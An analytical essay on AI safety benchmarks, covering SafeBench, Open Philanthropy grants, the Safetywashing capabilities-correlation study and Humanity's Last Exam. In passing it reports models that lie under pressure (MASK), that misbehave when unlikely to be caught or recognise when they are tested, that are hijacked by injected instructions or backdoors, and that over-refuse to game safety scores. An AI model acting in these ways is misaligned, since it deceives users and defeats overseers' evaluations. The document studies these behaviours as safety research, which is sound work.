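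This was also a call for research on designing safe systems, and benchmarks were not its main subject. It cautioned that a fixed set of test cases gives only limited assurance about how a system will behave in unprecedented conditions. The National Science Foundation later announced $10.9 million in awards, which went to 11 projects according to ExecutiveGov, a news site on government contracting. One is a framework for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training used for many AI agents. Whether that project fits the clause depends on whether it makes its agents safer or mostly better at their tasks.

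### SafeBench, 2024 to 2025

The benchmark prizes returned in 2024 with a stricter rule and new funding from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, which paid for three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. The new competition kept the name SafeBench, which *Race to the Top*, an essay in favour of safety benchmarks, had used for the cancelled prizes. Entries opened on 25 March 2024 and closed on 25 February 2025, and this time the organisers wanted actual benchmarks with code and data.

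The Center for AI Safety's prize rules now included the test. Every benchmark had to "clearly delineate safety and capabilities", because the organisers wanted to reward work on safety without speeding up AI in general. Judges also considered whether progress on the benchmark would be beneficial. *Challenges or prizes related to top problems*, an online list of competitions, gives this as one of six criteria, along with a clear assessment of safety, fine-grained scoring, ease of evaluation, appropriate difficulty and working code.

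Nearly 100 entries arrived. The Center for AI Safety listed the eight winners in a 2025 newsletter, *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*. The table's last column gives the most direct meaning of a better result on each benchmark.

| Winner | Prize | What it tests | What a better result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | Solving professional-level hacking challenges | The model is a better hacker |
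| AgentDojo | $50,000 | Resisting hostile instructions hidden in the data an agent reads | The agent is harder to hijack |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | Resisting hidden triggers that an attacker has planted in a model | The model is harder to sabotage |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | Exploiting 40 critical flaws in real web applications | The model is a better hacker |
| JailBreakV | $20,000 | Resisting attempts to trick models that accept images into breaking their rules | The model is harder to trick |
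| Poser | $20,000 | Telling from a model's internals whether it misbehaves when it is unlikely to be caught | The detector is better |
| Situational Awareness Dataset | $20,000 | A model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances | The model is better at, for example, recognising when someone is testing it |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Finding and correcting mistakes in biology lab protocols | The model is more useful in a laboratory, whatever the purpose |

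Four of the eight winners measure a capability, and they received $110,000 of the $250,000 in prizes. The other four fit the rule much better, and Poser fits it best. It supplies 324 pairs of models, in which one model is consistently well behaved and the other is not, and researchers compete to build a method that tells them apart. Since the models are fixed, nobody can improve the result by training a more capable one. A method might still benefit from using a capable model as an assistant, but the result would depend on capability much less than in a contest between models.

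### Cybench and "beneficial progress"

Cybench contains 40 tasks from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The tasks cover cryptography, web security and four other categories, and the hardest take people days. Cybench also splits the tasks into subtasks, so a model that completes only part of a task can earn some credit.

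Cybench is a strange winner if "progress on the benchmark" means higher scores. A model that solves more of its tasks is more dangerous in the wrong hands, and probably also better at programming and carrying out long plans, which are general capabilities. Defenders need hacking skills too, to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. But that makes the skill at best neutral for security in Bostrom's sense, unless defenders get it first, and a public benchmark does nothing to ensure that they will.

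Cybench makes more sense as a warning. The British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, have used it, and so has the AI company Anthropic. "Progress" could then mean that people know more about which models can hack. A rising score would be bad news, but it would be useful to know before the model's release. The benefit depends on somebody acting on the score, for example by delaying the release or adding safeguards. Use by two governments and a company is a good sign, but it isn't evidence that any result changed a decision.

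The organisers must have expected entries of this kind, because they promised to decide case by case whether to publish datasets that deal with dangerous capabilities. So the rule about delineating safety and capabilities can't have excluded every capability benchmark. It may only have meant that a benchmark should not mix the two. Cybench would then pass easily, since nobody would mistake a high hacking score for evidence of safety. But this reading does little to serve the rule's stated purpose, because developers can compete on a correctly labelled hacking test as easily as on any other.

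On its winners page, the Center for AI Safety said the judges had emphasised that the first-prize entries were useful for testing the most advanced models, were relevant to current safety problems, and had large datasets with broad coverage. These are good reasons to value a benchmark, but none shows that higher scores would be beneficial. The judges, who again included Hendrycks, seem to have accepted that a benchmark can be valuable for safety even when it would be undesirable for models to do well on it. The Center also hoped for more benchmarks on emerging capabilities, the topic that had prompted the note in the 2022 draft.

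Publishing the datasets was a separate and more questionable decision. All eight winners' datasets are public, including those on hacking and laboratory work, so developers can train on them. Keeping some Cybench tasks private would have reduced this risk while still letting evaluators use them to test models.

### Open Philanthropy's grants for agent benchmarks, 2023

In November 2023, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) invited proposals for benchmarks of *LLM agents*, systems in which a language model uses tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks over many steps. By July 2024 it had granted $25 million, a hundred times SafeBench's prize money. It later cited Cybench as a benchmark that the call had funded and that government testers had used, so two funders with quite different rules had both approved of Cybench.

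The call reversed the preferences of 2022. Applicants had to measure how well agents perform difficult real-world tasks. Projects like ETHICS and tests of whether models refuse harmful requests were ineligible. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the argument that benchmarks of agent performance might do harm by accelerating very powerful AI, but judged that the benefits outweighed this risk. In *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, a presentation for applicants, one slide read, "What about the capabilities externalities?" The presenter answered that makers could sometimes withhold a benchmark, and that most benchmarks were worth the acceleration because they led to better governance and more agreement about what AI can do.

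Ajeya Cotra, who led the call, had checked this judgement first. In her *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023), she asked 47 experienced people working on existential risk from AI whether the project would do more good than harm, and told them, "I expect this work to shorten timelines to superhuman AI". Thirty replied, of whom 25 were positive or leaning positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Even if all 17 who didn't reply had been opposed, a narrow majority of the 47 would still have been in favour. The survey was a sensible precaution against the unilateralist's curse, which Cotra wanted to avoid, but she chose the respondents herself and they may have shared the same blind spots.

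In the published answers, Oliver Habryka leaned positive but thought a lot depended on what the money paid for. He thought fine-tuning runs costing less than about $1 million were probably fine, but a $5 million run that trained advanced models on many game environments seemed bad to him. Nate Soares had no idea whether the call was good. He feared that evaluations would create a false sense of security, and he saw no workable plan for what people would do once they discovered dangerous capabilities. His objection is harder to answer than the worry about speeding up capabilities, because measurements that nobody acts on don't justify even a small acceleration.

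One critic objected in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* that at least two grants had gone to professors who were developing agents, including $1,045,620 for a Princeton benchmark of software engineering. Open Philanthropy had excluded projects mainly about building better agents, but people who know how to test agents often build them too. The subject of a benchmark can be as sensitive as the choice of grantee. Good Ventures' *Algorithmic Research Group* (2024) records a $1,052,500 grant for measuring how well agents can speed up AI research itself.

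### The 2025 call for harder tests

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy opened a second call, with typical grants of $0.2 million to $5 million. It worried that companies and governments were starting to rely on inadequate capability tests. Some AI companies had promised precautions, such as pausing training, if their models reached certain levels of capability, and those promises depend on tests that can reliably detect those levels. Several existing tests were too easy. A model that fails an easy test is probably not dangerous, but passing doesn't show that it is. Open Philanthropy wanted tests hard enough that a high score would be strong evidence of a serious risk, probably with tasks that take world-class experts days. It thought even Cybench measured only a precursor to the dangerous capability, because the benchmark doesn't directly test whether a model can discover the most valuable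 unknown flaws in software.

Open Philanthropy preferred tests of specific dangerous capabilities, such as attacking computer systems, to tests of general ones, such as programming. Its reason was that a narrow test measures the particular danger more accurately. A supporter of the capabilities-externalities test would probably share this preference for a different reason, which is that competing on a narrow skill should do less to advance general capabilities. The first item on Open Philanthropy's list of capabilities to measure was AI research and development, and improving that skill would be one of the most harmful side effects a benchmark could have. Open Philanthropy noted that companies already had strong commercial reasons to improve at it, which suggests that one more benchmark might not add much pressure.

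None of the five necessary criteria for new benchmarks concerned side effects on capabilities. The call came closest in a later part on infrastructure, where it offered to fund guidance on "avoiding turning dangerous capabilities into optimization targets", meaning goals that developers train their systems to reach. It also required benchmark makers to keep a representative set of tasks private so that evaluators could tell whether a model had seen the answers. This rule also makes it harder to train on the whole benchmark. Other features that the call listed as desirable, such as fine-grained scores, automatic graders and chances for an agent to get feedback and try again, help evaluators measure small improvements, but a developer could also use them to train a more capable agent.

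## Measuring the overlap statistically: the 2024 Safetywashing study

SafeBench's judges, like the researchers who filled in the X-Risk Sheet, had to decide by argument whether a safety benchmark mostly rewards general ability. While the competition was still open, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to settle the question with data in *Safetywashing*. They ran dozens of models on capability and safety benchmarks and checked whether the models that did well on the capability benchmarks also did well on the safety ones. Hendrycks, who contributed the idea, and Mazeika, who helped write the paper, had included a similar question about people in their 2022 sheet. Question 13 was whether general ability predicts a skill.

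The group uses *safetywashing* to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains. For example, a company might train a larger model, report that the model scores higher on a truthfulness benchmark, and advertise the result as safety progress, even though it had done no safety work.

### Twelve benchmarks and one capabilities score

The calculation starts with a table that has one row per model and one column per capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues used twelve benchmarks, including MMLU, MATH and tests of common sense, medical knowledge and grade-school arithmetic. They made one table for 26 chat models, trained to converse or follow instructions, and another for 27 base models without that extra training. All were open models that anyone could download, because closed models were technically awkward to include.

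The group next put the columns on the same scale, because a ten-point lead means more on a benchmark where models score close together than on one where they are far apart. It subtracted each column's average from every score in it and divided the result by the column's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. On a benchmark with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, a score of 65 becomes 1.5.

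The group then used *principal component analysis* to reduce the twelve columns to one. With only two benchmarks, each model would be a dot on a graph, with one score on each axis. If models that are good at one benchmark are usually good at the other, the dots form a long, thin cloud that slopes upwards. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's position along it is the single number that preserves as much of the variation between models as possible. With twelve benchmarks the cloud has twelve dimensions, but the calculation is the same.

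The component is a list of twelve weights. A model's capabilities score is the sum of its twelve standardised results, each multiplied by its weight. If the weights were all equal, each would be about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on everything would score about 3.5. The chat models' scores ranged from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct down to −7.56 for the smallest version of Qwen-1.5. Scores are relative to the models in the table, so zero means average for this group.

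The first component captured 70.8% of the variance among chat models and 78.3% among base models. These percentages largely reflect how strongly the benchmarks correlate with one another. If every pair of *b* benchmarks had the same correlation *r*, the first component would capture (1 + (*b* − 1)*r*)/*b* of the variance. The chat models' twelve capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675, which gives (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12, or about 70%. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a different set of twelve benchmarks, four of them economic, where the first component captured 79.4% of the variance.

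One reader asked why the group hadn't averaged the benchmarks instead. An author replied that the component gives more weight to benchmarks that separate models well, but suspected that averages would lead to very similar conclusions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) objects that this kind of analysis includes each benchmark's own errors in the capability estimate, whereas other statistical models exclude them. With twelve benchmarks, many of those errors probably cancel out.

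The other 29% of the variance matters more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes an analysis that found a second component, nicknamed "Claudiness" after a family of models that were strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. A benchmark that followed this component could correlate weakly with the capabilities score and still measure only skill. MATH, a milder example from the study itself, is one of the twelve benchmarks that make up the score, but its correlation with the score among chat models is only 61.5%.

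### A rank correlation worked by hand

Finally, Ren and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' capabilities scores and their scores on each safety benchmark, reversing the benchmark scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. Spearman's correlation depends only on how the models rank on each measure. The table below applies it to five invented models.

| Invented model | Capabilities score | Safety score | Capability rank | Safety rank | Difference squared |
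|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 4.1 | 78 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| W | 2.0 | 81 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| X | 0.3 | 60 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Y | −1.9 | 52 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Z | −4.5 | 55 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

For *n* models without ties, the correlation is 1 − 6*S*/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *S* is the sum of the last column. Here *S* is 4 and *n* is 5, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. It would be 100% if the two orders matched exactly and −100% if one were the reverse of the other. Zero would mean that a model's capability rank didn't help predict its safety rank.

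The group called this figure the *capabilities correlation* and treated anything below 40% as low. It set no fixed threshold for "high" but gave two figures for comparison: the 67.5% average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks, and the 81.5% correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing. The group also compared scores on each safety benchmark with the amount of computing used in training, which it knew or could estimate for 21 of the 26 chat models. The two measures mostly agreed.

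The paper's tables give correlations without margins of error, and 26 models is a small sample. By a standard approximation, a measured correlation of 81% is compatible with a true value from about 62% to 91%, and one of 40% with a true value from about zero to 68%. The real margins are probably wider, because eight of the 26 chat models are different sizes of Qwen-1.5 and hardly independent of one another. The strongest results hold up despite this uncertainty, but those close to the 40% line may not.

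### The results

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability. The table gives the main results as percentages, with chat models first because the paper draws its conclusions from them.

| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Better understanding of long passages | 88.8 | 90.5 |
| ETHICS | Better prediction of moral judgements | 82.2 | 70.3 |
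| ANLI | Fewer mistakes on text chosen to fool older models | 81.5 | 74.5 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Fewer common misconceptions | 81.2 | 69.7 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that a model acting as judge rates higher | 78.7 | 64.2 |
| GPQA | More correct answers to graduate-level science questions | 77.7 | 80.4 |
| Discrim-Eval | Less discrimination in decisions such as loans | 33.2 | 14.1 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Less stereotyping | 28.5 | −31.6 |
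| Human-written jailbreaks | Fewer successful attempts to get harmful answers | −31.4 | −79.2 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Less prejudice where the text doesn't settle the answer | −37.3 | 30.8 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Less harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9 | −48.3 |
| Sycophancy | Less repeating of the user's own opinion | −66.8 | −65.6 |
| WMDP, biology questions | Less knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5 | −92.5 |

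The study includes QuALITY and GPQA because researchers use them to study *scalable oversight*, which means supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Models' scores on both correlate with general capability at least as strongly as most capability benchmarks correlate with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that oversight methods developed on such datasets tend to be repackaged ways of making models more capable. The correlations don't establish this, because an oversight experiment might measure how much more accurate a human judge becomes with a model's help, and the study did not correlate that gain with capability. They do show that plain accuracy on these datasets is a poor measure of oversight, which the datasets' makers might well accept.

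TruthfulQA had changed the most. In 2021, larger models did worse on it, but by 2024 the multiple-choice version had an 81.2% correlation with general capabilities, consistent with what Zou and colleagues expected in 2022. When chat models wrote their own answers and a judge marked only whether they were true, the correlation was 32.8%, below the group's threshold for a low correlation, because a model can do well on that score just by being cautious. The correlation was 72.9% when answers also had to be informative, which requires knowledge.

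Tests of robustness to attack fell into two groups. *Static* tests, which reuse fixed examples that once fooled some older model, correlated strongly with capability. AdvGLUE adds typos and misleading rewordings to an ordinary language test. Its correlation was 65.5%, close to the 61.7% for the same parts of the ordinary test, so the attacks had added little distinct from general skill. ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that confuse image classifiers, had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary ImageNet accuracy. The second group had negative correlations with capability, between −28% and −43%. It included jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its rules, and attacks that search for small changes to an image that will make a classifier fail.

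The 40% threshold applies only to positive correlations, so MACHIAVELLI's −49.9% confusingly counts as "low", although a correlation of that size is far from independence. Safety researchers usually have more reason to pay attention to a negative correlation, because it suggests that the problem gets worse as models become more capable. A 2026 survey, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reports preliminary signs of this pattern in agents. On several benchmarks, more capable agents were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own initiative.

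The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests knowledge that would help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and the study counts wrong answers as safer. Without that reversal, the biology section's correlation with general capability would be +87.5%, higher than that of ETHICS or TruthfulQA, so WMDP is almost a capability benchmark. But with the reversal, making a model smarter lowers its safety score, and a developer who wants a better score has to remove or suppress dangerous knowledge. This is a good incentive as long as someone also reports general capability, since the easiest way to do well on WMDP alone is to enter a very weak model.

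### Calibration and the Brier score

How strongly calibration correlated with accuracy depended on the formula used to measure calibration. *Safetywashing* compared calibration with accuracy on the same questions, instead of with the capabilities score. For chat models on MMLU, the correlation was 95.5% using the Brier score and 20.1% using root mean squared calibration error, which is the typical gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. For image classifiers, the correlations were 98.5% and 15.2%, respectively.

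The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a model gives and the actual outcome. It splits into the squared calibration error and a term called *refinement*. Refinement is *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is how often the model is right at a given level of confidence. Lower is better for both. The table shows three invented models, each of which states the same confidence for every answer.

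| Invented model | Confidence | Right | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Q | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| R | 95% | 85% | 10 points | 0.13 | 0.14 |

P and Q are both perfectly calibrated, but Q has a much better Brier score because it is more accurate. R is overconfident by ten points, yet its score is also much better than P's. A developer competing on the Brier score could do well just by making a model more accurate, as Hendrycks had warned in 2022. Ren and colleagues still accepted the score for comparing calibration methods on a single model, where accuracy stays much the same.

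Calibration error, the preferred measure, isn't always independent of ability either. The paper reports that results did not change significantly between datasets, but its appendix gives a correlation of 47.9% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. That is above the paper's 40% threshold. The correlation fell to −7.0% after *temperature tuning*, a simple rescaling of a model's confidence. The contrast with the Brier score holds on every dataset, though its size varies.

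### How well had the arguments of 2022 done?

Safetywashing introduces most of its results with a list of what it calls dubious intuitive arguments for and against working on the area in question. It claims that such arguments predict the correlations poorly, and criticises alignment theory for relying on them. Robustness is its best example, because the same verbal argument applies to both the static tests and the jailbreaks, yet their results were very different.

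But Hendrycks and Mazeika's verbal arguments from 2022 had predicted the results fairly well. They had said that learning users' preferences makes models more generally intelligent, and the two benchmarks of user preference had correlations of 78.7% and 62.1% with capabilities. They had also said that truthfulness mixes accuracy with honesty. Hendrycks had expected seeking power to become more tempting as systems got more capable, and MACHIAVELLI's power score had a correlation of −46.1%. He had also thought that more capable AI would make better moral decisions, which fits the result for ETHICS. They were mainly wrong about adversarial robustness, which they had presented as an area where side effects were easy to avoid. Argument seems to have predicted results fairly well when someone was clear about what a high score would require, but measurement is still the better check.

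The measurement also reduces the older problem of Hendrycks setting the standard, building many of the benchmarks and then judging them. ETHICS and ImageNet-A, both largely his work, did badly. Anyone who doubts the result can download the same models and repeat the calculation.

### Correlation and acceleration

The X-Risk Sheet of 2022 asked whether a piece of safety work would cause AI to become more capable. A capabilities correlation only compares two rankings of finished models. A researcher can calculate it before releasing a benchmark, when the release can't yet have affected anybody's work, and the figure would be the same if the researcher never released the benchmark. It therefore cannot measure how much publication speeds up AI.

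QuALITY's 88.8% correlation, for example, shows that models with more general ability understand long passages better, but not that any developer built a more capable model because QuALITY existed. Finding that out would require comparing how quickly reading improved with and without the benchmark, or at least looking at what the people competing on it did. A reassuring correlation can mislead in the same way. MACHIAVELLI's scores fall as models become more capable, but developers could also use its games to train agents to pursue goals, and the correlation doesn't measure that use.

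A high correlation does support the more modest criticism that a rising score is poor evidence that anybody has done anything specifically for safety. The resulting harms are misleading claims and wasted effort by safety researchers, whereas Krueger worried in 2019 that safety researchers would themselves speed up AI.

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the group's summary of the study, focuses on wasted effort. It argues that if a safety property improves as models grow, others will improve it anyway, so safety researchers should work on the problems that remain. The title borrows from an essay by computer scientist Rich Sutton, who observed that methods that make good use of growing computing power eventually overtake those that don't. The summary adds that if AI systems begin to automate AI research, safety work may have only a small share of computing power and shouldn't use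 it on goals that amount to making models smarter.

### Advice to people who build benchmarks

Ren and colleagues recommended that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark report its capabilities correlation. In their view, benchmark builders should look for safety properties that don't correlate with capability, and developers shouldn't claim safety progress based on scores that rose with capability. They should also recheck the correlations when new training techniques come into use.

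Safetywashing argues against relying on instructions about how to use a benchmark. BBQ, a test of social bias, has a second set of questions whose answers are clear from the text. These ordinary reading questions were included for comparison and had a capabilities correlation of 76.8%. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported results on them as a safety metric for its Gemma models. Research on image corruption likewise began with metrics that controlled for a model's general accuracy, but later papers moved away from them. It is safer to build the control into the score itself, as calibration error does by leaving out refinement.

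Several of the same people followed this advice in a benchmark of honesty. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) give a model a reason to lie, such as having it write a press statement for a client whom the truth would embarrass. Honesty is hard to score without knowing what a model believes, so they also ask about the same fact neutrally, several times, and treat the model's consistent answer as its belief. They then check whether what it said under pressure contradicts that belief. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with the accuracy of the beliefs and −59.9% with honesty, so a developer can't expect to get a better honesty score on MASK by building a bigger model.

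One weakness of MASK is that a model that refused to discuss anything would score 100% for honesty. The score is the share of cases without a lie, and evading a question doesn't count as lying. The paper reports evasions separately, so readers can notice this.

### Which models, and trained how?

Readers of the group's summary raised the most serious objection to the method, that a correlation depends on which models are tested as much as on the benchmark. More capable models usually come out later, when developers also know more about safety training, so a benchmark could correlate with capability because safety research had worked. The group could also have got a lower correlation by choosing more small models with strong safety training.

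The five invented models show how large this effect can be. Suppose a new safety technique raises a model's safety score to 90. The correlation falls from 80% to −10% if only the developer of Z, the weakest model, uses the technique, but rises to 90% if only the developer of V, the strongest, uses it.

One co-author agreed that the correlations don't reveal any intrinsic or causal connection, and didn't claim that they would hold for more capable models or new training methods. The co-author proposed comparing only models trained in similar ways, and defended the figures as a practical starting point for judging which problems will persist. According to the study's summary, high correlations are even a goal, because researchers would ideally find training methods that make as many safety properties as possible improve with scale. A high correlation can therefore mean either that a problem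 was never distinct from capability or that safety researchers have solved it so well that every larger model benefits. To tell which, a funder would also need to know how the models were trained.

The study's appendix shows how much training matters. On human-written jailbreaks, the correlation was −79.2% for base models and −31.4% for chat models, probably because more capable base models are better at doing what a harmful prompt asks, while chat models have had varying amounts of training to refuse. This difference is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that using base models does not markedly change its analysis, though most of the strong positive correlations appear in both groups.

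*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested parts of this approach on newer models. It examined four safety benchmarks for agents, using MMLU and GPQA to measure capability. One of the benchmarks, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. On the first nine models, the share of safe records that a model labelled correctly had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU, which would have classed R-Judge as a capability benchmark, but the correlation fell to 0.16 on twenty models.

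The choice of metric mattered about as much as it had for calibration. On the same twenty models, R-Judge's official score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU. That score also had a more basic fault, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would get 0.69 and score higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. Wang and colleagues describe their work as exploratory, and their panel is small, so their results are better evidence that such correlations are unstable than for any particular value.

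### Safety properties that improve with scale

One can also accept the correlations but dispute the advice to leave the correlated problems alone, because faults that next year's model won't have can still hurt people this year. Ren and colleagues would leave such faults to the much larger number of people who already work on making models more accurate. That is reasonable if those people also care about the rare, dangerous mistakes that an average score hides.

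The advice also assumes that a problem which improves with scale will become small soon enough to matter, which a rank correlation can't show. If five models in order of capability scored 10%, 11%, 12%, 13% and 14% on a safety benchmark, the correlation would be 100%, but the best model would still fail six times out of seven. The paper occasionally mentions *slope*, meaning how many points a safety score rises as capability increases. A commenter thought it would be clearer to report how much scores vary between models. The author who replied largely agreed, and added that on a benchmark where scores barely move, a real safety method should stand out even if the correlation is high. By this reasoning, a high correlation is a good reason to leave a problem to others only if scores are also rising quickly.

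Another limit appears in a footnote to the summary. A benchmark may correlate highly with capability because it fails to capture the safety property it is named after. For instance, conversation ratings rise with capability, but this gives little assurance that a very capable model would follow its user's intentions when it had something to gain by not doing so. A high correlation therefore supports the conclusion that a benchmark follows capability much better than it supports the conclusion that the safety problem will solve itself.

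### Whether the safety score means anything

A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues say. A benchmark that scored models at random would pass with a correlation near zero. More realistically, developers may have an easy way to raise the score without improving capability or safety.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found one such way by looking for underlying factors in the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks, much as the 2024 study had done for capability. A single factor explained only 47% of the differences between models, so there was no general "safety" comparable to general capability. Three factors explained 77%, and the researchers labelled them strictness in refusing, truthfulness and harm that depends on context. Models that did well on HarmBench, which rewards refusing harmful requests,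 usually did badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. A developer could therefore raise a model's HarmBench score by making it refuse almost everything. The study didn't compare its factors with a capabilities score, but its results are a reason to check a new safety benchmark against other safety benchmarks as well.

AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues tested, has a similar loophole. It gives an agent harmful tasks and measures how much of each it completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of 18 models by this measure, and it had nearly the lowest GPQA score in the group. The AgentHarm score alone doesn't show whether it refused more than the others or was less competent.

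In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks using ideas from safety engineering, which defines risk by both the likelihood and the severity of harm. They found that 79% of the benchmarks relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. 81% tested only for risks that were already defined. These faults affect the capabilities correlation because calculating it doesn't test whether the safety score is sound, and if the score has little to do with harm, knowing whether it correlates with capability won't help much.

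Yu and colleagues also suggest combining failure rates with how often the dangerous situation arises. Suppose two chatbots each give a harmful answer to 2% of harmful requests, but one receives such a request once in every thousand messages and the other once in every ten thousand. The first will give 20 harmful answers per million messages, and the second 2. The first does ten times as much harm per message, but both have the same benchmark score, so a capabilities correlation computed from those scores would not reflect the difference.

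## Capability benchmarks built by safety organisations, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, safety organisations and their funders have backed several benchmarks whose makers openly say they measure ability, including Cybench, and have defended them as safety work. A capabilities correlation like the ones Ren and colleagues calculated can show that a safety benchmark mostly measures general ability, but it isn't useful when the makers already say they are measuring ability. People are unlikely to mistake a high score on one of these benchmarks for a safety improvement, but safety researchers may still be speeding up AI by building them, which is the worry that first motivated the test.

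Charlie Steiner, an AI alignment researcher, asked on LessWrong for someone to explain the point of benchmarking models on machine-learning tasks. The results were of little use in his own work, and he couldn't see who else needed them, except perhaps legislators, or police teams deciding when to break into a data centre and turn off the power. He thought the obvious beneficiary was a developer trying to build an AI that does machine-learning research, because a benchmark would show the developer where to improve it.

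Steiner did not object to tests of knowledge about biological weapons. Companies don't want to sell a model that helps people make them, so they have a commercial reason to act on a bad result. He was puzzled by tests of programming and research, where companies want the highest score they can get. Someone who had worked on WMDP was hesitant even about tests of dangerous knowledge, because a developer could use them to make a model better at designing weapons.

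### The answers Steiner got

One answer was that policy needs thresholds, because anyone who wants governments to restrict AI above some level of capability has to say what that level is. Many politicians doubt that AI will matter much, but would want to regulate it if they changed their minds. A rule that takes effect only when models reach a certain score should be easier to pass, because these politicians would give up little by agreeing to it now. It also lets people who predicted the score build up a track record.

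This argument holds only if a score tracks the danger closely enough to put in a law, and if politicians will act when a model reaches that score. The second condition looks harder to meet. One participant suggested asking political staff which result would persuade them. Another replied that staff aren't good at predicting this, and a third suspected that only AI automating everything in the real world would change their minds. Nate Soares had raised much the same doubt about Open Philanthropy's 2023 call.

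Another answer was that AI companies already have private tests, so a public benchmark mostly informs outsiders, such as legislators, journalists and safety researchers, about how capable the best models are. The strongest version came from throwaway 2025, a pseudonymous LessWrong user, who wrote that capabilities are "not bottlenecked on benchmarks" and that adding more is extremely unlikely to make a significant difference to progress. The same user conceded that building capability benchmarks is probably not the most effective thing a safety researcher could do.

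The argument's weak point is its assumption that private tests are as good as public ones. A company can have hundreds of tests and still lack one that is hard enough for its next model, carefully checked and absent from its training data. FrontierMath provides some evidence on whether companies would pay for such a test.

Some participants suggested other uses for benchmarks. Tests of machine-learning research might show when AI could take over much ordinary safety research, though the same score would show when it could take over capabilities research. Benchmarks might also persuade people in the technology industry who dismiss AI as a fad. The participant who suggested this pointed out that AI developers want to persuade those people too, because some may then invest. Another participant mentioned that the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy had compared makers of these tests to the cancer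 researchers whom cigarette companies used to spread confusion. Someone else found the comparison irritating because the evidence about smoking was far stronger than the evidence about AI risk has ever been.

The answers justify measuring capabilities fairly well, but they include much less about who should have access to the benchmark questions, and most of the possible harm depends on that access.

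### Humanity's Last Exam

In January 2025, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data, released a very hard academic test. Hendrycks, the Center's director, was a senior author, and Mazeika and Ren were among the organisers. Hendrycks and Mazeika had earlier written the X-Risk Sheet, and Ren was first author on the 2024 study of capabilities correlations.

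*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a new test because older ones had become too easy. Leading models were scoring over 90% on MMLU, which left little room to tell them apart. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes and asked experts around the world for questions with one clear answer that nobody could quickly look up. They tried each question on leading models and rejected it if the models got it right. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), people made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models got wrong, and reviewers cut these to 2,500. The best model at launch, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.3%.

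Phan and colleagues justified the exam by the information it provides. They wrote that precise measurement is essential for research, governance and the public, and wanted to give everyone a "common reference point". A high score would suggest expert ability on academic questions with definite answers. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)* adds that a high score would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own. In their introduction, Phan and colleagues don't discuss whether the exam might also help developers build more capable models.

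Someone filling in the X-Risk Sheet for the exam would have to tick at least two boxes. Question 12 includes reasoning among its general goals, and the paper emphasises mathematics problems that test "deep reasoning skills". Question 13 is whether education strongly predicts the skill, and hardly anybody without a graduate education could answer many of the exam's questions. The exam meets SafeBench's rule about separating safety from capabilities, but only because its makers don't call it a safety measure. CAIS still lists the exam next to SafeBench on *Field Building*, its web page of projects to support the research community.

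*A Human-Centered Critique of the Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* describes the exam as explicitly designed to push AI capabilities beyond the limits of older tests. Phan and colleagues gave a different purpose, though the exam could still have that effect. One critic on LessWrong argued that benchmarks had been a core method of increasing capabilities for at least a decade. The critic concluded that people who want to work on alignment should leave benchmarks to capabilities researchers, who would make them anyway. But if somebody else would have made a similar exam, this one did little harm, which leaves only the critic's complaint about wasted time.

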